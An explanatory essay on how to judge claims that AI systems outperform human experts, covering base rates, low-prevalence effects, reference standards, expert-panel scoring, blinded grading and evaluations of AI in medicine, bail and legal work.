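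The base rate also depends on whether the firm counts contracts or clauses. If 5% of a client's contracts contain a forbidden clause, an AI that judges whole contracts with the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a precision of 32%, and lawyers with the experts' 80% and 95% would reach 46%. If the AI instead judges each clause separately with the same specificity, and one clause in a 60-clause contract is forbidden, it would wrongly flag about six of the other 59. The firm therefore can't compare one vendor's figure for contracts with another vendor's figure for clauses.

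Firms often run a keyword search before anyone reviews the documents. This raises the share of relevant documents, which helps precision. It also removes the documents that were easiest to rule out, so the reviewer's specificity will probably be lower on what remains.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of case, so they change when the mix of cases does. Arp and colleagues showed this with two detectors of malicious Android apps. They combined the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones, taken first from Chinese app stores and then from Google Play. The base rate was the same both times. The sensitivity of one detector, Drebin, fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A link to Google Play was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the detector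 had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from.

Amazon's agent dismissed 82.7% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. A company whose false alarms mostly concern malicious files should therefore expect a result nearer the lower figure. It should also ask why the overall figure is given as 73.4%, since weighting the published category results by their numbers of harmless cases gives about 69%. In the AIDA test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which an attacker probes a website for weaknesses. Only two came from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, so the 96.9% detection rate hardly measures performance on that more serious step.

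Nearly everyone who comes for medical screening is healthy, and many of the scans are easy to clear, whereas journals choose cases because they are puzzling or instructive. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on journal cases that included no healthy patients, so the formula can't convert the system's score into a predictive value for a clinic. The score isn't a reliable estimate of the system's sensitivity there either. Doctors and AI would both probably do better on ordinary illnesses than on the journal's puzzles, and the gap between them might change.

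An enriched test is easier than real work if researchers pair advanced cancers with healthy volunteers, and harder if they pick subtle cancers and healthy patients with suspicious-looking scans. Readers should check how the researchers chose the negative cases as well as the positive ones, because at a low base rate most flagged cases are negative.

### People miss more when targets are rare

Experts also behave differently when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in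 the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in their share of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real. An experiment that varied only the share of cancers was impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% would require them to read thousands of normal scans.

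Other experiments mostly agree. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task made people miss targets four times as often. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which radiologists seldom do. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. But in an experiment reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people didn't miss rare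 targets more often, perhaps because the task was easy.

Unlike the radiologists in the mammogram study, an AI that runs at a fixed threshold doesn't become more reluctant to report disease when disease is rare. A laboratory test with many positives therefore tends to overstate both how many cases the experts would catch at work and how many false alarms they would raise. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the experts in the 200-scan example became more reluctant by the same amount as those radiologists. With bell-shaped scores, as assumed earlier for the AI, their sensitivity falls from 80% to about 66% and their specificity rises from 95% to about 98%. Among 10,000 patients with a base rate of 1%, the AI then finds 24 more diseased patients than the experts do, instead of the ten implied by the original figures, and raises about 800 more false alarms, instead of 495. The enriched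 test therefore understated both the AI's advantage in finding disease and its disadvantage in false alarms.

### Re-estimating a published result

An organization can redo most published results for its own base rate in an afternoon.

1. Find the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and calculate sensitivity and specificity from them. Don't rely on the names of the measures. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers that defined "false alarm rate" as the share of harmless cases flagged, and others that defined it as the share of flags that were wrong. For the AI in the 200-scan example, at a base rate of 1%, the first is 10% and the second is 92%.

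2. Estimate the local base rate from a random sample of past cases, taken at the point in the work where the system would run. If 5 of 500 past alerts were real attacks, the base rate is about 1%, but anything from 0.3% to 2.3% is plausible.

3. Put the low, middle and high base rates into the formula. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range, and using a false alarm rate that reflects the organization's own harmless traffic. For Amazon's agent, the range in step 2 gives a precision of between 1% and 8%.

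4. If the study gives results by type of case, weight them by the local mix. If it doesn't, ask the vendor for them.

5. Do the same for the human experts, then repeat the sum with a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity to allow for the effect of rarity. A better method is to slip known cases into the experts' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to check quality.

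6. Turn the percentages into a weekly workload. Out of 1,000 alerts with ten real attacks, Amazon's agent would pass on nearly all ten along with about 263 false alarms. A precision of 3.6% sounds hopeless, but the analysts would have 273 alerts to read and not 1,000. Whether that is worth an occasional missed attack depends on the costs of each error.

7. Run the system on a thousand or so unselected past cases. When positives are very rare, nearly all the flags will be false alarms, so the share of cases flagged is a good estimate of the false alarm rate even before anyone has checked the answers. If a vendor promises 99% specificity and the system flags 11% of ordinary cases in which about 1% are positive, the promised specificity doesn't hold there. Past cases that are known to be positive can then provide a separate check on sensitivity.

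## Deciding which answers are correct

In the 200-scan example, someone had to establish which 100 patients had the disease before anyone could count hits and misses. Those answers are the reference standard. If they come from the same kind of experts the AI is claimed to outperform, the AI is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right.

A good reference standard is therefore independent of both contestants. The usual sources run roughly from most to least independent:

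| Source of the answers | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome or laboratory test | Months or years of follow-up, or an invasive procedure | Often exists only for people whom someone already suspected |
| Reproduction by machine, such as rerunning an attack on a program | Little per case, once someone has built the test environment | Suits few tasks; can confirm a reported flaw but can't show that the rest of the code is sound |
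| Blinded expert panel | Several specialists' time on every case | Experts with the same training make the same mistakes |
| Single expert | One specialist's time | One person's habits and lapses become the right answer |
| AI grader | Usually a few cents per case | May share the tested system's errors, and repeats its own across thousands of cases |
| The vendor's own staff | Little, for the vendor | They want the product to win and may recognize its answers |

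The order is only a guide. A hospital may learn less from biopsies of an unusual group of patients than from a panel that assessed every patient. A vendor's doctors who grade without knowing whose answer they are reading may do better than an AI grader that nobody has checked. Some work, such as drafting a contract, has no single right answer, so graders can only say which version they prefer.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

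A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, independently of what the radiologist or the AI concluded from the scan. But most patients never have one, as Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, and getting results for every patient in a dataset would take an enormous investment. Doctors mainly biopsy patients they are worried about. If they overlook a cancer, it may never be recorded in the data, and the evaluation then can't credit an AI that would have detected it.

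*The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty in bail decisions. The court finds out whether a defendant turns up only if the judge releases that person before trial, so nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 105 (15%) miss their court date. An AI would also release 700, but it would jail 100 people the judge released and release 100 the judge jailed. According to court records, 40 of the first 100 missed their date, so the AI would have prevented those 40 failures. Nobody knows how many of the second 100 would have missed theirs. If none had, the AI's failure rate would be 9.3%, and if all had, it would be 23.6%. The AI beats the judge only if fewer than 40 of the second 100 would have missed their date.

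A researcher might use released defendants with similar records to estimate how many of the jailed defendants would have missed their court date. If 20% of the released group missed theirs, the AI's rate would be 12.1%, which looks clearly better than the judge's. But the judge saw the jailed defendants in court and may have had good reasons to jail them that aren't in the data. In that case, 20% is too low for the jailed defendants, and the AI may not be better than the judge.

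The best-known claim of this kind rests on such an estimate. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated courts following their algorithm and found that it could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The review also describes a comparison where the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that some American courts give to judges, misclassified defendants more often than judges did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined the same tool in Wisconsin and found that it tended to be harsher than the judges when they disagreed. Its researchers also couldn't observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved if the judge had asked only for a signature.

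Where courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed. How those people behave after release helps to show what similar jailed defendants would have done. This evidence doesn't exist for defendants whom every judge would jail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats the correct label in such cases as undetermined, and an evaluator can do the same by reporting a best and a worst case, as in the example.

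Hospitals can do better by following up a random sample of the patients whom neither the doctor nor the AI flagged. Without this follow-up, any patient whose disease both missed counts as correctly judged healthy, and the measured sensitivity of both the doctor and the AI is too high.

### Scoring an AI against a panel's vote

When no outcome or test is available, researchers usually ask several experts and take the majority answer. Suppose three experts judge yes-or-no cases, each is right 85% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

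0.85³ + (3 × 0.85² × 0.15) = 93.9%

The vote is clearly better than any one expert, but it is wrong on about 6% of cases. A perfect AI would disagree with it only on those cases and score 93.9%.

An equally good expert from outside the panel matches the vote when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 80.7% of the time (0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061). A panel member matches it 87.3% of the time, because his or her own vote helps decide the answer and is outvoted only when the other two members agree on the opposite one.

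| Contestant | Truly right | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100% | 93.9% |
| AI whose errors are independent of the panel's | 90% | 85.1% |
| AI that repeats all the panel's errors and adds some of its own | 85% | 91.1% |
| Expert outside the panel | 85% | 80.7% |
| Panel member | 85% | 87.3% |

The third row is worrying because that AI is no better than the experts, yet it scores ten points higher than the outside expert and also scores higher than a more accurate AI. This can easily happen if developers train an AI on labels from the same group of experts who later supply the test answers, because the AI learns their mistakes along with their skill. If it reproduced the experts' vote perfectly, it would score 100%, which is higher than an AI that was always right would score, because the vote is sometimes wrong.

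In the last two rows, panel members gain about 6.5 points from being scored against answers they helped set, so a fair human baseline needs experts from outside the panel. Researchers who have only the panel can score each member against the other members' answers.

Adding experts to a panel helps if their errors are independent. For example, if five experts are each right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority answer will be right 97.3% of the time. Adding experts helps much less if they all learned the same rule of thumb, because they will all be wrong on the cases where it fails. High agreement within the panel doesn't rule this out, since experts who share a mistake also agree.

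*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a way to show that an AI is more accurate than human experts even when it is marked against those experts' answers. Two experts who are usually right must usually agree, so their rate of agreement limits how accurate they can be. For equally good experts, the upper limit is the square root of that rate, provided that one expert being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. In the example, any two experts agree 74.5% of the time, so their accuracy can be at most 86.3%. The AI's score against the panel is a lower bound on its true accuracy. A perfect AI scores 93.9%, which is above the experts' limit, so it must be better than the average expert. The 90% AI is also better than the average expert, but the method can't show this because its score of 85.1% is below the limit.

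The floor holds only if, on cases the panel got wrong, the AI is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the panel's answer. An AI that copied every panel error could score 88.1% and pass the test while being right only 82% of the time, which is worse than the experts. A buyer should therefore ask who labelled the training data before trusting a high score against expert opinion.

### Cases on which the experts disagree

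Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, showed that measured human accuracy can depend heavily on whether the experts who supplied the answers agreed with each other. They used 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists had supplied the answers and three others had provided a human baseline. The three averaged 95% accuracy where all five agreed, but only 63% where the five split three to two, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

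Mixing cases on which experts agree with cases on which they disagree makes a weak system look like an expert. On enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. A vendor could call that parity, but the gap widened to 0.35 on the X-rays where all five radiologists agreed. For tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, the radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 on the unanimous cases to 0.72 on the most divided ones, while the AI models stayed at about 0.76. The models came out ahead on the divided cases without reading them any better, because the radiologists no longer had a standard they could match.

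Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. In the three-expert example, the panel is unanimous on about 62% of cases and is right on 99.5% of those. When it splits two to one, the majority is right only 85% of the time, no more often than a single expert. The same is true when a third doctor is called in because two disagree, which is common practice. Elangovan and colleagues advise treating the third doctor's answer as one more opinion, since a different doctor might have decided the other way.

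Cases on which experts all agree are usually the easy ones, but a hospital may want an AI mostly for the hard ones. The hospital needs patient outcomes or laboratory tests to decide which answers are correct in hard cases, because asking more experts may only confirm that the question is difficult.

### A hospital that looked into the answers

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 watching managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital evaluate five AI tools. The managers, who were radiologists themselves, began with the published accuracy figures. These were mostly the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The figures looked excellent, so the managers ran pilots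 on the hospital's own cases, and all five tools disappointed them.

| Tool | Reported result | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | One of four experts drew each outline; a neuroradiologist revised it | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 for landing within 12 months of the experts | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
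| Mammograms | 0.93, or 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, or about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some cases, one radiologist for most |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Agreement of two senior chest radiologists |

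Looking for an explanation, the managers began asking how anyone had decided which answers were correct. When they viewed a colleague's tumour outlines on the screen, they disagreed about where the edges should be, because the field has several standards that give different results. The bone age team realized it didn't know how often its own experts agreed with one another, or with themselves on a second reading. The right reference standard can also depend on how the tool will be used. The chest team relabelled enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal" because it wanted its tool to pick out urgent cases.

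The hospital judged both breast tools against weaker evidence than the developers had used. The developers had relied heavily on biopsies and long follow-up, while the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist. Some of the disappointing results may therefore have come from the radiologist's mistakes rather than the tools'. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was false. Without that evidence, the managers couldn't tell which was wrong when a tool and the radiologist disagreed, and the future of both tools remained undecided.

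The managers went ahead with the other three tools without a firm measure of their accuracy. They thought the existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. With the triage tool, radiologists would still read every X-ray, so wrongly marking an ordinary case as urgent would do little harm. Both reasons seem sound, but neither supports a claim that the AI outperforms radiologists.

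The managers also found that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's evaluation hadn't seen the patients' earlier images, which radiologists always use for comparison in practice. The developers had withheld them so that people and AI would work from the same input. The two published accounts differ on how the developers decided which answers were correct. The 2021 paper lists biopsies as their standard, while the 2023 article describes a breast cancer tool whose developers took their answers from radiologists looking at a single mammogram. Withholding the earlier images lowered the human baseline in either case, but it made the answers less reliable only if the 2023 article is right.

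Lebovitz and colleagues advise managers to ask vendors how they chose their reference answers, and to treat reluctance to answer as a serious warning sign. They also suggest searching technical reports for "ground truth" (the developers' term for a reference standard) and "label". For regulated medical tools in the US, the Food and Drug Administration publishes this information on its website.

### Blinding the graders

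When answers are free text, someone has to decide whether, for example, "pulmonary embolism" matches "blood clot in the lung with strain on the heart". A grader who knows which answer came from the AI may unintentionally grade it more leniently or more harshly. Blinding prevents this by hiding the source of each answer.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used blinding in the most important of their six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, April 2026), reports the Boston study that Michigan Public covered. Five of the experiments used written cases and took physicians' scores from earlier studies, and the sixth used emergency patients.

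| Experiment | Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | 143 | Correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3%, in first place for 52% | Scored lower on the 101 cases with a human baseline |
| Written reasoning on teaching cases | 20, in four stages each | 78 of 80 answers perfect | 28 of 80 for senior doctors, 16 of 72 for residents |
| Managing a patient's care | 5 | Median 89% | 34% with usual resources, 41% with GPT-4 |
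| Older diagnostic cases, never released publicly | 6 | Median 97% | 74% with usual resources, 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | Similar to GPT-4, slightly better overall | 553 practitioners, whose estimates varied far more |
| Emergency patients | 76 | 67.1% to 81.6%, depending on the stage | 50.0% to 78.9% |

Two physicians graded the AI's lists for the published cases and gave the same score 84% of the time (kappa 0.66). The AI did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% for earlier cases), but the difference could easily be due to chance. It chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 cases.

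In the emergency experiment, o1, the older GPT-4o and two senior physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what was in the patient's record at that point. Two other physicians graded the lists from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
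| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admitted to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the blinding. Software extracted the diagnoses from each answer, a language model spelled out the abbreviations, and every answer became a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of the lists with the originals and found one error. The graders also tried to guess the source of each list. In the Science version, one answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of lists and the other for 83.6%. The second grader guessed correctly on 15.2%. If these are all shares of the same total, that grader guessed on 16.4% of lists, and more than nine in ten of those guesses were right. The blinding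 therefore worked for most answers, but the source of some was still recognizable.

The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the emergency lists, with a kappa of 0.51. This disagreement is unlikely to have produced the AI's lead. When graders don't know whether a list came from the AI or a human, their random errors affect both groups' scores and tend to make a real difference look smaller.

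The reference standard was less independent than the grading. According to the preprint, the same two graders decided each final diagnosis by reading the whole record, including later visits. Using later outcomes is a strength, but the treating doctors wrote much of that record. By the time of admission, their assessments were also in the notes that the AI and the two physicians read, so anyone who repeated a treating doctor's opinion had a good chance of matching the final diagnosis. That may partly explain why everyone improved and why the gap between the AI and the better physician nearly closed.

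Brodeur and colleagues list several limits. They tested only text, while doctors also look at and listen to patients. They covered six aspects of clinical reasoning, mostly in internal and emergency medicine. Clinicians had tidied up many of the written cases for teaching, which may make an AI look more capable than it is. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often about who needs care first and where to send them, not the exact diagnosis. o1 also did not clearly improve on earlier models in every area. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield added that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated in a group such as elderly people.

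Both o1 models date from 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do on the same cases. Any weakness in the reference standard would affect a test of a newer model just as much.

### Whether long lists win

A critic who writes as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring favours whoever writes the most. The management cases, which produced the widely quoted result of 89% against 34%, are scored with a checklist. One question offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for ordering useless tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. In another experiment, graders marked the AI's plan for a patient with Crohn's disease "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy.

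The objection is strong for the management cases. Physicians tend to write down what they would do, and they get no credit on a checklist for leaving things out. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier study, so the graders marked only the AI's answers and could hardly have been blind to the source. But length can't easily explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also readily produce long answers, and it scored only 42% on the same cases.

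This objection is much weaker for the emergency experiment, because nobody could list more than five diagnoses. The AI still led by 12 and 17 points at triage. The cap doesn't remove the problem completely, since a physician who listed only two diagnoses would have been at some disadvantage. allenlimd describes the 67.1% as the share of cases in which the AI put the right diagnosis first, but a match anywhere in the list of five counted.

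Two other results help separate length from skill. On the 101 published cases with a human baseline, the AI was right 66.3% of the time with its first answer and 81.2% with its first ten, so the longer list added about 15 points. It beat the physicians on both measures, and listing more can't improve a first answer. On the teaching cases, the researchers also counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included. The AI had no significant advantage there, which allenlimd cites as evidence that it does worse when the measure calls for focused judgment. But this measure also rewards long lists, so if length were driving the results, the AI should have gained from it here too. The 18 AI answers are too few to settle the matter.

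Anyone designing a similar evaluation can avoid most of the dispute by giving the AI and the experts the same limit on the number of answers, reporting the first answer separately, and deducting points for harmful or wasteful suggestions. Those deductions matter most if the AI will recommend medical tests, because each test a hospital runs costs money.

### AI graders and vendors' staff

Many evaluators now use language models to grade answers or label cases because it is so cheap. The newsletter writer bhargavpatelmd describes research in the journal Radiology: Artificial Intelligence on models that read old radiology reports and label the scans, which are then used to test other AI systems. The labels were systematically wrong, partly because the diseases were rare and partly because the models mishandled negation, as in "no sign of pneumonia". This account is brief and secondhand, but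 the problem with rare diseases follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose an AI labeller has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 100 of 10,000 scans show a disease. It labels 95 of those 100 scans as diseased, along with 495 healthy ones. A perfect AI would flag all 100 diseased scans but only 95 of the 590 that the labeller marked as diseased, so its measured sensitivity would be 16%. A hospital that trusted the labels would reject this perfect AI. An AI that tended to make the same errors as the labeller would score far higher, just as a copy of the expert panel did.

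Human labellers with the same error rates would cause the same damage, but they rarely label 10,000 scans unchecked. The usual safeguard for an AI grader is to have people regrade a sample of its work. Microsoft's in-house physicians did this for MAI-DxO, though outsiders would have provided a stronger check. The sample should include answers from both the AI and the human experts, because a grader that favours one side distorts the comparison more than one that is equally strict with both.

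A buyer can do the same when a vendor's employees have graded the test. It asks for the raw answers, removes anything that shows their source, mixes the AI's with the experts' and gives a random sample to its own specialists. The specialists should check answers the vendor marked wrong as well as those it marked right, since a vendor can favour its product by grading the experts too strictly. If they check 100 of the AI's accepted answers and find no mistakes, the share that the vendor wrongly accepted is probably below 3%.

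## Judging legal work that has no single right answer

Two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both do good work, so there is often no objective test of who was right. Evaluators have instead marked the work against an answer key, compared it with a senior lawyer's rulings, or asked experts which of two unsigned pieces of work is better.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that legal tasks vary greatly in how easy they are to evaluate, depending on how clear the correct answer is. If an AI sorts requests for advice by area of law, lawyers can sort the same requests and compare the results. An AI that prepared court filings would matter far more to the profession, but a filing has no single correct version to compare it with.

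### Answer keys and rubrics

The best-known legal claim based on an exam dates from 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, which most US lawyers must pass before they can practise. Eric Martínez later found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam once. Among people who passed, he put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile. Both calculations used the same GPT-4 answers, and only the human comparison group changed.

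For longer work, evaluators often expand the key into a rubric, a list of points that earn marks and mistakes that lose them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rubrics pick out better work on 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each document at three levels of quality, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate at things like precision and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers either scored the documents on rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two documents.

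Lawyers who chose between two documents picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), close to the 50% expected by chance. Scoring a document on a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, while choosing between two took 1.9. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual rubric items were ties, so the items usually did not distinguish the better document from the worse one.

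These rubrics may have been poorly suited to the differences the researchers created. A rubric also shows where a document lost marks, which a preference alone doesn't. But a vendor's high rubric score is weak evidence that a lawyer would choose its memo over a colleague's. *JudgmentBench* can't settle that question either, because an AI wrote all the documents.

An AI grader can make a rubric even less informative. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded three AI systems' answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85, 88 and 90 points. The human examiners had scored the answers lower and thought one was much worse than the other two. GPT-4o is an old model and graded only three answers, but the result is a reason to have lawyers re-mark a sample of the AI-graded answers.

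### What a won case shows

Court results are one possible measure of legal work, since somebody wins. Garfield AI, an English law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts, won a trial in June 2026. The win shows that the firm could take a claim through to a judgment in its favour, but it is very little evidence of how accurate the firm's work is.

Suppose a good firm wins 80% of trials like this one, and a mediocre firm still wins 60% because most of these debts are owed. If the firm initially seemed equally likely to be good or mediocre, one win raises the chance that it is good from 50% to only 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). Even this small increase assumes that nobody picked the case for publicity because it went well.

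A long record of wins would be better evidence only if the cases were comparable. Yang and colleagues decided against using court outcomes to measure the quality of legal writing. They point out that a strong brief may fail because the facts are bad, and a weak one may succeed when the law clearly favours the client. A firm that accepts only easy claims could therefore win more often than a better firm that takes hard ones. To compare them, an evaluator would have to give both firms the same cases, which courts don't do.

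### A senior lawyer's rulings

Contract review is easier to test because firms already have senior lawyers check junior lawyers' work. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, using senior lawyers' rulings as the reference standard. The best models matched or exceeded the human reviewers' accuracy in determining legal issues. The models took seconds rather than hours, and the researchers put the cost saving at 99.97%. The researchers worked for Onit, which sells legal software.

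Like a panel's vote, this design counts the AI as wrong whenever it disagrees with the senior lawyers. That would be a serious defect in medicine, but it matters less for contracts, where the senior lawyer may be the person entitled to decide. Whether a limit on liability is too low, for example, depends partly on how much risk the client will accept, which is the client's choice and not something a test can determine.

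There is also little outside evidence to appeal to. In Stanford Law School's interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, law professor Julian Nyarko says that few people have hard data on which provisions end in disputes, and that even academics don't agree on what makes a good contract. A senior lawyer's ruling therefore partly reflects their firm's policy. Another firm's senior lawyers might rule differently on the same clause, so a buyer learns more by having its own senior lawyers rule on a sample of its own contracts.

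The same caution applies to a still-cited 2018 study in which the contract-review company LawGeex put its AI at 94% accuracy and lawyers at 85%. Accuracy meant agreement with the people who set the answers, and a firm with a different tolerance for risk might have set different answers.

The cost figure needs adjusting too. A 99.97% saving cuts the cost of a $100 review to three cents. If a lawyer who costs $200 an hour has to spend 15 more minutes checking the AI's review than a junior lawyer's, the saving falls to about 50%.

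### When the experts are judges

Deciding who should grade a judge's work is harder. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), law students had also taken part in the experiment, so GPT-4o could be compared with both judges and students.

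GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while sympathy influenced the judges, at least at the margins. The experiment had no defined correct outcome, so it shows that GPT-4o decided differently from the judges but can't by itself show which decided better.

Posner and Saran nevertheless conclude that GPT-4o was the worse judge. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their reasoning that it decided nearly the same way as the students, who are presumably worse judges than professionals. Posner and Saran also argue that judges are right to depart from rules when following them would produce a bad outcome. The argument is plausible, but it takes the judges' behaviour as the standard, so an AI could match the judges but never outperform them. Someone who thinks a defendant's charm should not affect an appeal would conclude from the same results that GPT-4o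 was the better judge.

A second kind of experiment comes closer to having an answer key. When people from different states sue each other, a court must first choose which state's law applies. An older rule picks the state where the harm happened, while the modern American standard picks the one with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Holger Spamann and Daniel Klerman tested federal judges on both. Their summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (posted by Lutzi, 2023), reports that judges were less predictable than expected even under seemingly clear rules. Judges told to apply the modern standard tended to decide by the old rule.

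University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described AI models' results on a choice-of-law case. The models applied the governing rules consistently and made no mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. That is good evidence that the AI applied the rule better in cases where a rule dictates the outcome. Posner still doubted that it made for better judging, since law students are rigid in the same way and he questioned whether people would want them as judges.

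### Sixteen professors compare answers

In the third method, experts decide case by case, without first writing down what makes an answer good. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used it in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, with 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools who all teach from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers kept 40. Some have a settled answer, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Others need an explanation, such as why the law treats quantity but not price as an essential term in a sale of goods.

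Each professor answered ten questions they hadn't written. They were told to spend no more than about three minutes on each, do no research, and answer as they would in office hours or after class. Google's standard Gemini 2.5 Pro and its NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook, answered all 40 questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, some between two AI answers, and chose the answer they would rather give a student. They could also flag any answer as harmful to learning.

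| | Win rate | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, against professors | 75.9% | 3.4% |
| NotebookLM, against professors | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Average professor, against the AI systems | 24.7% | 12.1% |
| Range among professors | 3.0% to 51.2% | 1.0% to 39.8% |

The best professor was about as good as the AI. One professor beat Gemini in direct comparisons, by a margin that could be due to chance, and one tied with NotebookLM. As judges, all the professors preferred the AI's answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. The AI's lead was about the same on all four types of question, from recalling a case to arguing about policy.

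The human baseline fits the claim that AI gives better quick answers after class, but not a claim about legal research or considered advice. Writing 90 words in three minutes leaves little time to think of exceptions. A professor with an hour and a library would presumably do better, though an AI with more room to write might too.

Only 16 of the 60 professors invited served as judges, and they came disproportionately from the highest-ranked schools. They were apparently also co-authors of the paper, since 16 of its 21 authors are professors at 14 law schools outside Stanford, which matches the participants exactly. Having co-authors as judges would normally raise concerns about bias, but Nyarko, who led the study, says that many participants hadn't expected the AI to come close to their performance, so any bias probably ran against it.

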